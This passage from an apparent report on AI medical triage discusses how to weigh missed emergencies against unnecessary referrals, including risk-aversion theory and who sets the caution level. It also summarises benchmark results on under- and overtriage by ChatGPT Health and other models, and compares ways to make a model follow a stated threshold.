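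### Weighing harms and being averse to risk

A high cost ratio reflects a judgement that a missed emergency does much more harm than an unnecessary referral. Risk aversion is a tendency to give the worst outcome more weight than its harm and probability justify. Someone can have either without the other. An assistant with a ratio of 50 and no risk aversion is still very cautious, because it refers anyone with more than a 2 percent chance of an emergency.

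Most people are averse to risk, at least with money. In experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, between 56 and 81 percent of participants gave up some expected winnings for more certainty. In a separate study, researchers offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were averse to risk, and they became more so as the stakes rose.

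The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such preferences can be rational. In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement that each better outcome would bring, weighting each improvement by a function of its probability. For a risk-averse person, that function is lower than the probability itself, such as the probability squared.

In triage, having an emergency is worse than not having one, whatever the assistant advises, so the squaring applies to the chance of no emergency. Suppose missing an emergency is 10 times as harmful as making an unnecessary referral. An assistant that used the true probabilities would refer anyone whose chance of an emergency was above 9.1 percent. Squaring lowers that threshold to 4.7 percent. Someone at the new threshold has a 95.3 percent chance of no emergency, which squares to about 90.9 percent and leaves a weight of 9.1 percent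 for the emergency.

According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024), Buchak also thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk aversion. If we raise the probability to the power that gives this weighting, the threshold falls to about 3.6 percent. A person with no risk aversion and a cost ratio of about 27 would behave the same way. An observer who sees only the decisions can't tell these two people apart, so a cost ratio that researchers infer from a model's decisions may also reflect risk aversion.

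These calculations also suggest settling the disagreement over the cost ratio before the one over aversion, because the cost ratio shifts the threshold more. Raising the ratio from 10 to the 55 implied for pulmonary embolism lowers the threshold from 9.1 to 1.8 percent, while going from no aversion to Buchak's limit lowers it from 9.1 to 3.6 percent.

### Taking risks for someone else

Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone else and know how they feel about risk, we should choose as they would. When we don't know, we should assume they are as averse to risk as a reasonable person could be. Suppose an acquaintance hurts his shoulder, and you don't know whether the cause is a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice is safe but does less good. Buchak thinks you should give him ice, even if you would gamble on heat for yourself. If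 a pulled muscle is very unlikely, though, you should use heat.

An assistant usually knows nothing about a new user's attitude to risk, so under this principle it would refer at the lower threshold. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial adviser who is more cautious than her client may deprive him of a good return, and he could fairly complain. They argue that treating his complaint as less serious than one about a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

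The objection has some force in triage, where it isn't always clear which option is safer. For someone without insurance, a hospital bill could mean missing the rent. But for most people, the worst result of an unnecessary trip is much milder than that of a missed heart attack. Buchak's principle seems sound for a single stranger who has adequate insurance, when the hospital isn't full.

An assistant advises many strangers, and the principle doesn't say how to combine the risks to them. Mogensen shows that the order of the calculation matters. Suppose a missed emergency is as bad as 10 unnecessary trips to hospital, and 10,000 people each have a 4 percent chance of an emergency. If we first work out what is best for each person, with risk aversion at Buchak's limit, everyone should go to hospital, because 4 percent is above the 3.6 percent threshold. Suppose we first add up the harm to the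 whole group instead. If everyone stays at home, there will almost certainly be about 400 missed emergencies, which are as bad as 4,000 unnecessary trips. If everyone goes, there will be about 9,600 unnecessary trips. The totals are so predictable that risk aversion hardly matters, and everyone should stay at home.

Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours starting with each person, but accepts that this conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we ought to do. Buchak extends her theory to a whole society by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their place in it. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that her method can recommend options that everyone affected would reject.

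### One choice or the whole run of choices

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine is choosing when it can't bear responsibility itself. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine might stand in for an individual user, for the human who used to make the decision, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of such decisions at once.

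In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A designer, however, might have to set one policy for 100 such cases. Always choosing the first accident would save 100 people. Avoiding the gamble then looks unreasonable, because always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

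Her second example is about a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

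Thoma concludes that a machine acting for individuals should sometimes be averse to risk, while one acting for a designer or regulator should not. She sees drawbacks to both. Acting for individuals will almost certainly produce worse results overall. Acting for designers gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and leaves users living with choices they would have rejected. A designer can't avoid the problem by saying that the machine acts for everyone, because the two perspectives lead to different settings. Thoma briefly mentions a robot nurse that has to decide whether a symptom justifies raising an alarm, a task close to triage.

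For triage, the designer's perspective seems the better starting point because one threshold will apply to millions of conversations, and patients referred unnecessarily will compete for beds with those who have real emergencies. A patient may care only about tonight, but he could later need urgent care himself and have to wait because others were referred unnecessarily.

However, the argument for ignoring risk aversion has a limit, because Thoma assumes that the cases are independent, so that good and bad luck cancel out. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. A hundred tosses are a good bet only because each has its own outcome. If a single toss decided all hundred bets, the player would have an even chance of losing $75,000.

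An AI model's errors can resemble that single toss, because a model that misjudges the early signs of respiratory failure may do so for everyone who describes them in a similar way. A developer therefore has good reason to be extra cautious about conditions on which it hasn't tested the model well, even if ordinary bad luck gives it no reason for extra caution.

### How much control to give the user

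Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose research OpenAI funded, distinguish two ways of designing an AI agent that takes risks on people's behalf. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or tightly limits that attitude, and users choose among tools with known records. They also list several compromises between full user control and full developer control. An agent could follow the user within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, come in several fixed versions, or behave differently when the stakes are higher.

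One of their options, matching the agent to attitudes common in the user's demographic group, would be a bad idea in triage. Two people with the same symptoms would get different advice because they belonged to different groups. If people on low incomes often avoid hospital because of the bill, the assistant might treat that as a willingness to take risks and tell more of them to stay at home.

Giving users full control creates a different problem, because those who ask for much more caution take medical capacity from other people. Those who ask for less mostly endanger themselves, and adults may already refuse medical care, but there is a limit to how much danger a developer can responsibly let a user accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car, which shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

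A default that users can adjust within limits therefore fits triage best. A hospital or public body could set the default ratio and the range of adjustment. Someone who lives alone, two hours from a hospital, might reasonably ask the assistant to refer earlier. The developer should publish the miss rate and false-alarm rate at each setting, much as American pension plans must show the past returns of each investment option. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar records for AI travel assistants, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

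Yamin and colleagues recommend that when nobody has stated a trade-off, a system should ask for one or use a clearly stated default that favours safety. Asking is reasonable when a hospital installs the software or a user opens an account, but much less so when someone is short of breath. The advice that person gets will depend on the default.

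## What current AI models do when no caution level is stated

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later. In their prompt, they asked how urgently a patient should act but did not specify how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. The answers therefore show its default caution level, at least for that prompt.

### The ChatGPT Health test

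Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health on 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions. One gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The team ran each of these 60 case descriptions in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark from someone else about how serious the symptoms were. In each of its 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

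Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. The results for those were:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Not urgent enough | Correct | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | – | 35% | 65% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 1% | 77% | 22% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 52% | 48% | – |

ChatGPT Health overtriaged about two-thirds of the mildest cases but never sent any of those patients to the emergency department. Most of these errors would have led to an unnecessary routine appointment. Under a contract that counts only trips to emergency care as false alarms, none of the 83 errors would count.

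ChatGPT Health overtriaged 34 percent of the mild cases when it had test results and 95 percent when it had only symptoms. For a young man with a sore throat, it advised staying at home all 16 times when the vignette included a negative test for strep (a bacterial infection) and a normal blood count. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. People typing at home rarely have such results, so the overtriage rate for their mild cases is probably closer to 95 percent than to 34.

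Normal test results could also suppress an unrelated warning. One vignette described a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a suicide crisis line number appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal blood test results.

Remarks from friends and relatives affected the advice mainly in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The advice shifted in 8 of 240 answers without a remark and in 32 of 240 with one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is higher than the ratio calculated from the raw figures because the statistical model adjusts for differences between vignettes.

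Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were. Some of the remarks were also false alarms instead of reassurance. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, undertriage was slightly lower with a remark (13 percent) than without one (18 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. The remarks clearly made the advice less consistent, but there is little evidence that they made it less cautious overall.

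### Four vignettes behind the 52 percent

Ramaswamy and colleagues got the 64 emergency answers from only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without findings. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 undertriaged answers.

If the 64 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the undertriage rate would be about 40 to 63 percent. But asking about the same four patients 16 times each reveals little about other emergencies. One of the journal's referees made a similar point in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

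After the same referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling these with the original 64 answers would lower the undertriage rate from 52 to 17 percent. The pooled rate is no better an estimate of undertriage in emergencies generally, because it depends on how many obvious and less obvious cases the researchers chose to write.

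The 52 percent also leaves out 384 answers to 24 borderline vignettes, such as suspected appendicitis or a suspected blood clot in the leg, for which the physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going to the emergency department. Adding these to the 64 answers about clear emergencies gives 448 answers about cases that might need emergency care. ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice than the physicians would accept in 35 of them (8 percent), and did not send the patient to the emergency department in 314 (70 percent).

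ChatGPT Health's level of caution is clearest in borderline cases. When physicians considered either of two options acceptable, it chose the less urgent one 73 percent of the time.

### Whether the format caused the errors

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use and told Pulse Today that it continually updates the model. Unlike an ordinary conversation, the prompt required a single letter as the recommendation, restricted ChatGPT Health to the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. Ramaswamy's team replied that their clean, organised descriptions probably made the task easier, citing a trial in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. However, real users can also answer clarifying questions.

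*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the answer format mattered, starting with the researchers' own cases. When asked about an asthma attack and required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When the models could answer in their own words, both recommended it every time. An early version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability, was causing the failures.

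The team then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the result reversed. They used the original prompt, a version rewritten in a patient's own words, and that rewritten version with a request for a one-letter answer. The table shows how often each system sent the four emergency patients to the emergency department:

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
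|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| *Undertriage rate* | *52%* | *17%* | *50%* | *21%* |

Two AI models scored the free answers and sometimes disagreed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim does not hold in general.

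All the free answers that counted as undertriage told the patient to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without findings, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, so the scorers put this advice at 24 to 48 hours. Calling it a missed emergency seems harsh, because a patient without a meter who followed it would have gone to the emergency department. A buyer could avoid this problem by adding a level for care within hours.

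Across all 60 vignettes, about 60 percent of the free answers made emergency care depend on information the model did not yet have, and 37 percent included a question for the patient. No patient could reply, because the test ended after one answer. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and thought that seeing a doctor within 48 hours was defensible for the asthma patient. This is one physician's opinion of a small sample, but asthma accounts for most of the 52 percent.

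But the format does not explain everything. In the asthma vignette with findings, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, which can mean that someone is becoming too tired to breathe. With the original prompt, all 12 answers from the six models sent this patient to the emergency department, while the January version of ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 variations. The six models saw only one of those variations, but ChatGPT Health got that one wrong too. Still, the 52 percent does not measure the share of emergencies it would miss in real use.

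### Where the warning gets lost

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for where triage goes wrong inside three small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to tell whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer for a case.

While the models were reading the case, the classifier was nearly perfect, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00 whether or not a multiple-choice question followed. Just before the models answered, its AUROC had dropped to about 0.87 in the smallest model, about 0.8 in a larger one, and about 0.5 in the third, which is no better than chance. The models had apparently encoded the urgency while reading, but the signal weakened before they answered.

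This supports treating estimating danger and deciding what to advise as separate problems. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered the internal features associated with the answer format in the smallest model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. The models were also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Multiple choice lowered the smallest model's accuracy but raised the accuracy of the other two.

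### Similar accuracy, different caution

*AcuityBench*, the test by Linzmayer and colleagues, covers many more cases. It includes 527 with a single clear level, about half of them emergencies, from sources such as online forum posts, patient messages and written vignettes. Twelve models answered each case as a multiple-choice question and again in ordinary conversation, where another AI model judged how urgent the advice was. Five of the models and the average for all twelve are shown here, as percentages of all the clear cases:

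| Model | Overtriage, multiple choice | Undertriage, multiple choice | Overtriage, conversation | Undertriage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |
| *Average of 12* | *17.9%* | *11.5%* | *4.7%* | *23.8%* |

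In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct level 79 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini 78 percent, but Gemini tended to err towards overtriage and GPT-5-mini towards undertriage. A ranking by accuracy would hide this difference. Using Gemini instead of GPT-5-mini on these cases would avoid about 74 undertriage errors and add about 67 overtriage errors. Anyone who thinks undertriage is worse should prefer Gemini here, although the trade-off would be less favourable in a service with few emergencies. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini during the January test.

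All twelve models overtriaged less and undertriaged more in conversation than on multiple-choice questions. When a model's two answers differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91 percent of the time on average. In emergencies, this was often because the models opened with a milder suggestion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw the same pattern in four emergency vignettes, whereas *AcuityBench* has 262 clear emergencies. A company that tests its chatbot only with multiple-choice questions could greatly underestimate how often it undertriages people in conversation.

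Sometimes one model is simply better than another. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 answers to respiratory questions from each of three newer models:

| Model | Undertriage | Overtriage | Undertriage in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% | 8 of 50 |
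| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% | 11 of 50 |

ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged the least without overtriaging more than the other models. Greater caution cannot explain this result, so the model must have been better at telling serious cases from mild ones. It still undertriaged 8 percent of the high-risk cases.

### Confidence during severe errors

Most of these tests leave out the questioning that triage normally involves. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) turned the records of 4,041 emergency department visits into simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient, typically with eight rounds of questions and answers. Eleven models read completed conversations and chose a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

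The models undertriaged between 34 and 62 percent of visits, meaning they assigned a less urgent level than the one in the hospital record. The rate was 37 percent for GPT-5.6 and 41 percent for Claude Fable 5, the newest models in any of these tests, which date from the summer of 2026. These rates are high partly because a difference of just one level counts, such as level 4 instead of level 3. The hospital's level may also be wrong, as it often was in the Californian hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied. The main results do not include overtriage, so they cannot show whether a model was not cautious enough or just inaccurate. MedGemma, a small medical model, never assigned either of the two least urgent levels and still undertriaged about 41 percent of visits.

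Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the models were less confident when they made severe errors, such as putting a level 1 or 2 patient at level 4 or 5. If so, software could pass low-confidence cases to a nurse. Most of the models that made enough severe errors to judge were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident, on average, in their severe errors. That is encouraging, but the averages do not show how many severe errors a confidence cut-off would catch, or how many correct answers a nurse would also have to review.

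In a separate experiment, the models asked the questions themselves. After ten rounds, they had obtained 58 to 68 percent of the facts that the simulated patient could report. GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most, but it had the highest undertriage rate when judging completed conversations. A buyer should therefore test separately how well an assistant asks questions and how well it uses the answers.

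### Fever in Nigerian clinics

A model's default may also suit one health system better than another. *IyawoBench v2.0* tested three models on 200 artificial cases of fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 Nigerian clinics. The researchers work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI platform in such clinics. Each case included vital signs and a malaria test result, and the models had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment at the clinic.

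| Model | Emergencies not referred immediately (of 100) | Same-day cases referred immediately (of 60) | Same-day cases kept at the clinic (of 60) | Clinic cases referred (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 51 | 4 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 34 | 21 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 0 | 29 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every emergency but treated most same-day cases as emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B almost never referred anyone unnecessarily, but it told 77 of the 100 emergency patients that they could seek care later that day. An earlier version of the benchmark gave all three models a perfect safety score because it counted any referral of an emergency patient as safe.

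The best choice depended on the penalties for each error. When missed emergencies carried the highest penalty, immediately referring every patient, which needs no AI, beat all three models. Half the cases were emergencies, which favored that policy. When the penalties reflected nearly full hospitals, Llama 3.1 8B did best, even though it delayed 77 emergencies. Most clinics would probably conclude that the penalty for missed emergencies was too low, not that they should use the model.

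### What the defaults have in common

Current models usually recognise emergencies that match a textbook description. In the multiple-choice part of *AcuityBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro undertriaged fewer than 1 percent of emergencies, although the small model Qwen 2.5 7B undertriaged 34 percent. Models seem to miss emergencies more often when the patient still looks fairly well but could deteriorate. The evidence for this is more limited and comes largely from the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

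Overtriage of mild cases is also common when a model has to pick a level, but the rate varies widely. Among cases suitable for home care, Linzmayer and colleagues found rates from 13 percent for GPT-5-mini to 84 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The underlying model is a poor guide to how cautious a product will be, since ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini when it overtriaged 65 percent of such cases. The two tests used different prompts and cases, and OpenAI may have given the health product extra instructions.

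Results also depend on who writes the messages. The twelve models chose the correct level for 79 percent of the clear cases in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, but for only 61 percent of posts by patients on a Reddit medical forum. The gap is partly due to HealthBench's larger share of emergencies, which the models classified correctly more often. On the Reddit posts, accuracy ranged from 37 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 85 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer who wants to know an assistant's default caution level therefore has to test the finished product in conversation, with messages from the kind of people who will use it.

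## Making a model keep to a stated caution level

An assistant may miss too many emergencies because it does not recognise them, or because it recognises them but still advises waiting, giving too much weight to avoiding unnecessary trips. Yamin and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University developed a way to tell these causes apart using only a model's answers, and tried it on the ChatGPT Health vignettes.

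### Poor recognition or poor weighing

Each model answered two questions about each case, in separate conversations. One asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, and did not mention costs or what would happen next. The other asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Separating the conversations stopped the model from adjusting its estimate to fit a decision it had already made.

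Yamin and colleagues then looked for the cost ratio that best explained a model's decisions. Suppose a model gives five patients a 3, 8, 15, 30 and 70 percent chance of an emergency, and sends only the last three to hospital. Its referral threshold is between 8 and 15 percent, so its cost ratio is between about 6 and 12. Real decisions don't always split cleanly at one probability, so they fitted a logistic curve to all of a model's decisions to find the threshold. Referring only patients above that threshold generally reproduced 80 to 100 percent of the model's decisions.

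The last step compares the answers with the physicians' labels. The model's probabilities give an ROC curve, while its decisions give one operating point. A low curve means poor recognition, and a badly placed point on a high curve means the wrong caution level. A point below the curve means the decisions are worse than the model's probabilities allow, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

AUROCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 on 576 variations of the vignettes, 64 of which were emergencies. When the prompt didn't specify how bad a missed emergency or a false alarm would be, the models the researchers compared with ChatGPT Health caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 percent. ChatGPT Health had caught 48 percent, with a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent.

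Those 64 emergencies came from only four vignettes, so the high AUROCs mostly show that the models rated a few asthma and ketoacidosis cases as riskier than the others. On a larger set, which added textbook cases and counted the borderline cases as emergencies, the AUROCs were 0.86 to 0.94.

Yamin and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that much of ChatGPT Health's undertriage came from an unstated preference against referring people. On a smooth ROC curve with an area of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent corresponds to a sensitivity of about 85 percent. A high threshold could explain missing about 15 percent of the emergencies, but ChatGPT Health missed 52 percent. The researchers acknowledge that its operating point was below the curve, though by much less on the larger set. They suggest that it may not have applied any single trade-off consistently.

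The January version of ChatGPT Health could not be rerun, and its instructions have not been published by OpenAI, so the curve comes from GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. When asked for a yes or no without being told how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary trips, all the models tested gave more weight to missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health's reluctance to refer may therefore have come from its instructions, or from having to choose among four levels of urgency.

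### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

The cheapest way to set a caution level is to write it into the prompt. Yamin and colleagues listed a cost for each error, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 100 down to 1/100. No sensible hospital would treat an unnecessary visit as 100 times worse than a missed emergency, but the wide range shows whether a model responds to the number. They then calculated the ratio that each model's decisions implied:

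| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | followed it closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, without reasoning | barely moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |

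"Reasoning" here means working through intermediate steps before answering. Telling the models the threshold itself, such as 9 percent, gave similar results.

When the prompt stated a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. More caution alone would have increased unnecessary referrals, so stating the ratio must also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its estimates.

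A buyer can partly correct for a model that responds too weakly to the stated ratio. If a model told to use a ratio of 50 behaves as though the ratio were 30, the buyer can ask for a higher number and check the result. This stops working once higher numbers no longer change the model's behavior.

Yamin and colleagues recommend stating priorities in ordinary language, but the prompt they used is closer to a formula, so their results don't show that a general instruction such as "err on the side of caution" would produce a predictable caution level.

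### Models that ignore the number

Liu and colleagues got much worse results from four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave the models eight facts about each of 768 women, including her age and blood glucose, and asked whether her risk of developing diabetes was high or low. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios, from 1/20 to 20, and the researchers tested three wordings of the instruction.

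A model should answer "high" more readily when a missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and less readily when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. Liu and colleagues checked for both changes and whether the answers moved in the right order across all the ratios. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed.

Both passes came from the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. With one rewording, Qwen-2.5-32B became *less* likely to answer "high" as missed cases became more serious. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the response depended mostly on the size of the number, regardless of which error it described.

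The models' internal activity contained both pieces of information they needed, but the models mostly failed to combine them. Simple classifiers could use this activity to predict which women had diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods, with an AUROC of about 0.83. A classifier could also identify which error the prompt described as worse from the early layers of every model.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested older models that had to answer immediately, and most of the smaller models in Yamin and colleagues' study also barely adjusted their caution when they could not reason first. Applying a cost ratio takes arithmetic, which is probably easier for a model that can work through it. Predicting diabetes from a few numbers also differs from judging symptoms, and even a good model often can't use those numbers to tell people with diabetes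 from those without it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's response stays the same when the instruction is reworded, which Yamin and colleagues mostly did not. The similar results for stated ratios and stated thresholds are somewhat reassuring, but buyers shouldn't assume that a capable model will respond the same way to two versions of an instruction.

A model can also become more cautious without following the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models general-knowledge questions and told them to abstain unless their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have made the models abstain more, but the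 rate changed by less than one percentage point. Moon also cites a study in which four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose, which again suggests that more capable models respond better.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can have the model estimate only the probability and have ordinary software compare it with a threshold, instead of asking the model to apply the cost ratio. TriageGO, which advises nurses, already works this way. As Yamin and colleagues suggest, software can try each threshold on a modest sample of locally reviewed cases to find the least harmful one.

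This method works even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as they rank patients correctly. Suppose a model always reports half the true risk. At a cost ratio of 10, the hospital should refer people whose true risk is above 9.1 percent, and the model will report about 4.5 percent for someone at that level. The search will therefore arrive at a threshold of about 4.5 percent, even if nobody knows the model underestimates risk.

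The method can't correct a wrong ranking. If a model gives nearly everyone with early respiratory failure a lower estimate than people with sore throats, any threshold low enough to flag the patients with respiratory failure will also flag those with sore throats. The threshold may also stop working when the developer updates the model or a different group of patients starts using the service, so the hospital has to refit it from time to time.

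Thresholds tend to perform better on the cases used to choose them than on new ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) chose a threshold to make 97 percent of accepted answers correct, but only 94.2 percent were correct on held-out cases, nearly twice the intended error rate. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for deciding when a patient needed to give more information. These limited false positives to 10 percent on one set of cases, but the figure was 15 to 16 percent on another. Hospitals should therefore set aside some reviewed cases for checking the threshold, and make it slightly stricter than the contract requires.

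The reviewed cases should come from the service that will use the assistant. When Moon fitted a threshold on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at one of the settings than giving the models the option to abstain.

Some models keep giving the same few probabilities. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a model that directly reported its confidence in a diagnosis gave either 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60 percent of cases. If a triage model gives 600 people a 5 percent chance of an emergency, a threshold must treat all 600 the same way. A developer should check for this before promising a hospital fine control over the model's caution.

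A triage assistant could also be well calibrated overall but far too confident about a particular complaint, such as asthma. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports* (2026) found that two models' probabilities were well calibrated on average. But on whether a cancer had invaded bone, one of them gave its answers an average probability of 0.845 and was right half the time.

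Finally, the threshold has to control what the patient reads. Linzmayer and colleagues found that models give milder advice in conversation than on multiple-choice questions, so a chatbot that writes its reply freely may soften a decision to refer. The software should make the decision first, then have the model write a reply that begins with that decision.

### Training the caution level into the model

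A developer can also train a model to follow a stated threshold. Moon tried this with a small model, OLMo 3 7B, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training. It also stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon specified in advance.

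Training may work better for a single fixed level. In earlier research that Moon describes, one model trained to adjust to different penalties for errors responded only weakly to them, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, beat an external threshold when the penalties were high. A company that wants the same level of caution for every user could therefore reasonably build it in by training. This wouldn't work for a hospital that needs to change the level when its beds fill up, because it usually can't retrain the model, and certainly not in an afternoon.

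### Fixed rules for red-flag symptoms

A rule can send anyone with a particular symptom to emergency care, regardless of the model's estimate. The trauma surgeons' eight criteria for calling the full team are rules of this kind, and a chatbot could have similar ones for a drooping face or a tongue that swells after a wasp sting.

Rules apply the same way every time, anyone can read them, and reassuring information can't switch them off. For example, a rule would have kept ChatGPT Health's suicide crisis banner in place even when the vignette included normal blood results.

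But a rule ignores everything else about the patient, so it can lead to many unnecessary referrals. We should judge a rule only by the people it adds. Suppose a rule refers 300 people whom the model would have kept at home, and 6 of them have emergencies. That is 49 unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency caught, so the rule is worth having only if a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Ashour and El-Banna found that symptom checkers for the public, many of which follow fixed rules, generally favoured sensitivity over specificity.

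Rules also help least with the cases models handle worst. Textbook emergencies are the easiest to write rules for, but current models already recognise most of them. A rule for an asthma patient who still looks fairly well is much harder to write. Rules are probably best used to set a minimum level of caution for a few conditions in which minutes matter, with a threshold for everyone else.

### Asking another question or calling a nurse

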